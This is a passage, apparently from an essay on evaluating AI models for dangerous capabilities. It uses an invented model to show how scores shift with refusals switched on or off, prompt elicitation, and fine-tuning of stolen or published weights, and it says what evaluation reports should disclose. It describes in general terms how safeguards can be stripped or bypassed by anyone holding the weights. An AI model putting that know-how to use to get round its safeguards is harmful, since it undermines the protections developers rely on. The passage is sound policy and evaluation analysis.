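| Weights kept private but stolen | 58%, if the thief has suitable examples | Above the threshold |
| Published weights | 58% or more | Above the threshold, and the developer can't undo the release |

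The 12% score is too low for assessing misuse, because an attacker will try more than one prompt. For the monitored service, the developer can use the 31% score only if the weights are well protected, since anyone with the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security for models above its thresholds for the same reason.

The developer should also ask what would happen if someone could reliably bypass the refusals. Suppose a version without refusal training or filters scores 44% with the same prompts and tools. This is still below 50%, but with only 200 tasks the 95% confidence interval runs from about 37% to 51%. A developer that acts on its best estimate would call the model safe enough on this measure, while one that acts whenever it can't rule out a dangerous capability, as OpenAI did with Astra, would strengthen its safeguards.

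The 58% score represents a realistic attacker only if that attacker could obtain the 500 examples. If an expert needs two hours to write each one, the set takes 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. A well-funded group could manage that, but a lone novice probably couldn't. If someone publishes a similar set online, the novice can use it too, and the developer's assessment is out of date even though the model hasn't changed.

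Suppose the developer trains a new version on more laboratory questions. It scores 35% as released, almost three times the old score, and 59% after fine-tuning on the same 500 examples. The new version is much more useful to someone who simply asks it for help, so the developer may need stronger safeguards for the service. It is hardly more useful than the old one to someone who has the weights and can fine-tune them on those examples. A rule based on the direct score would trigger a new assessment, but a rule based on the fine-tuned score would not. The developer needs both scores because it has to protect against both kinds of user.

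### When a simpler test is enough

Fine-tuning a model for every kind of dangerous task takes a lot of compute. With 20 kinds of task, three learning rates and five repeats, evaluators would have to train 300 copies of each version they wanted to test. They would also need good examples of each task, which may be dangerous to collect. OpenAI argues that frequent releases require tests that scale, with occasional deeper studies to check that the quick tests are still valid.

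Frequent testing also has drawbacks. Anthropic's first policy required new evaluations every three months, which led teams to prioritize frequent testing over better methods. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late because staff were improving the elicitation, and it lengthened the interval to six months. It also admitted that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it was unlikely to have substantially underestimated the models as a result. But even a quick test should include these techniques, since they require far fewer resources than fine-tuning.

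A direct evaluation is also the right test for some questions. A developer that wants to know whether its refusals and filters work has to test the product with them switched on. Google DeepMind uses evidence such as refusal rates and resistance to attempts to bypass safeguards when it judges the risk that remains after mitigation. A simple test is also enough if the model passes the threshold, as it might when a developer has already trained it on similar tasks, because more elicitation won't change that result.

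The difficult cases are models that score well below the threshold. Evaluators could use an earlier in-depth study to decide which of them need a full test. In the invented example, fine-tuning raised the score by 27 points, from 31% to 58%. If a later version scores 25% with good prompting and tools, the same gain would take it to 52%, so it needs the full test. A version that scores 10% would reach only 37%. However, poorly prepared models often gain more from fine-tuning than well-prepared ones, so this estimate could be too low for a model that scores badly from lack of practice. The method is safer when the later version has had similar training to the one studied.

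### What a useful report contains

If the same model can score 12%, 31%, 44% or 58%, an evaluation report has to give readers enough detail to choose the score that fits their situation. For the invented model, the entries might look like this:

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| System tested | The September version with search and a code tool; refusals and filters active for 12% and 31%, absent for 44% and 58% |
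| Tasks and scoring | 200 laboratory tasks; a refusal counts as a failure; threshold of 50% |
| Known preparation | 40,000 general laboratory questions in the training data; no copies or paraphrases of test tasks found |
| Elicitation | 30 prompts tried on separate practice tasks; best prompt used; one scored attempt per task |
| Adaptation budget | 500 examples, 1,000 hours of expert work, three learning rates, five runs at each |
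| Actors represented | A funded group of specialists with the weights, but not a large state programme |
| Result | All four scores with their uncertainty, and the average as well as the best fine-tuned run |

An evaluation should report the adaptation budget together with the actors who could match it. Readers learn little from "We fine-tuned the model on 500 examples" unless the evaluator explains who else could do the same. The budget is also the B in the definition of reachability, and without it readers cannot tell whether a score of 58% is close to the model's limit or only the result of a small first attempt.

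Preparation will probably be the hardest item to get from developers, since training data is a trade secret. Anthropic reserves the right to remove details of its training methods from public risk reports, but promises to disclose when it does. It also plans to show outside reviewers a nearly complete version, and requires this when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version omits important information. Other developers could handle preparation similarly. The public report would state how closely the training data resembled the test and how the developer checked, and the reviewers would see the evidence.

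Some details should stay private because they would help an attacker. A developer can publish the number of fine-tuning examples and the hours they took without publishing the examples themselves. Barnett and Thiergart make a similar exception to their disclosure rule for information that would alert malicious actors to new threats. Outside experts could still examine the private material and report whether the adaptation budget was realistic for the actors named.
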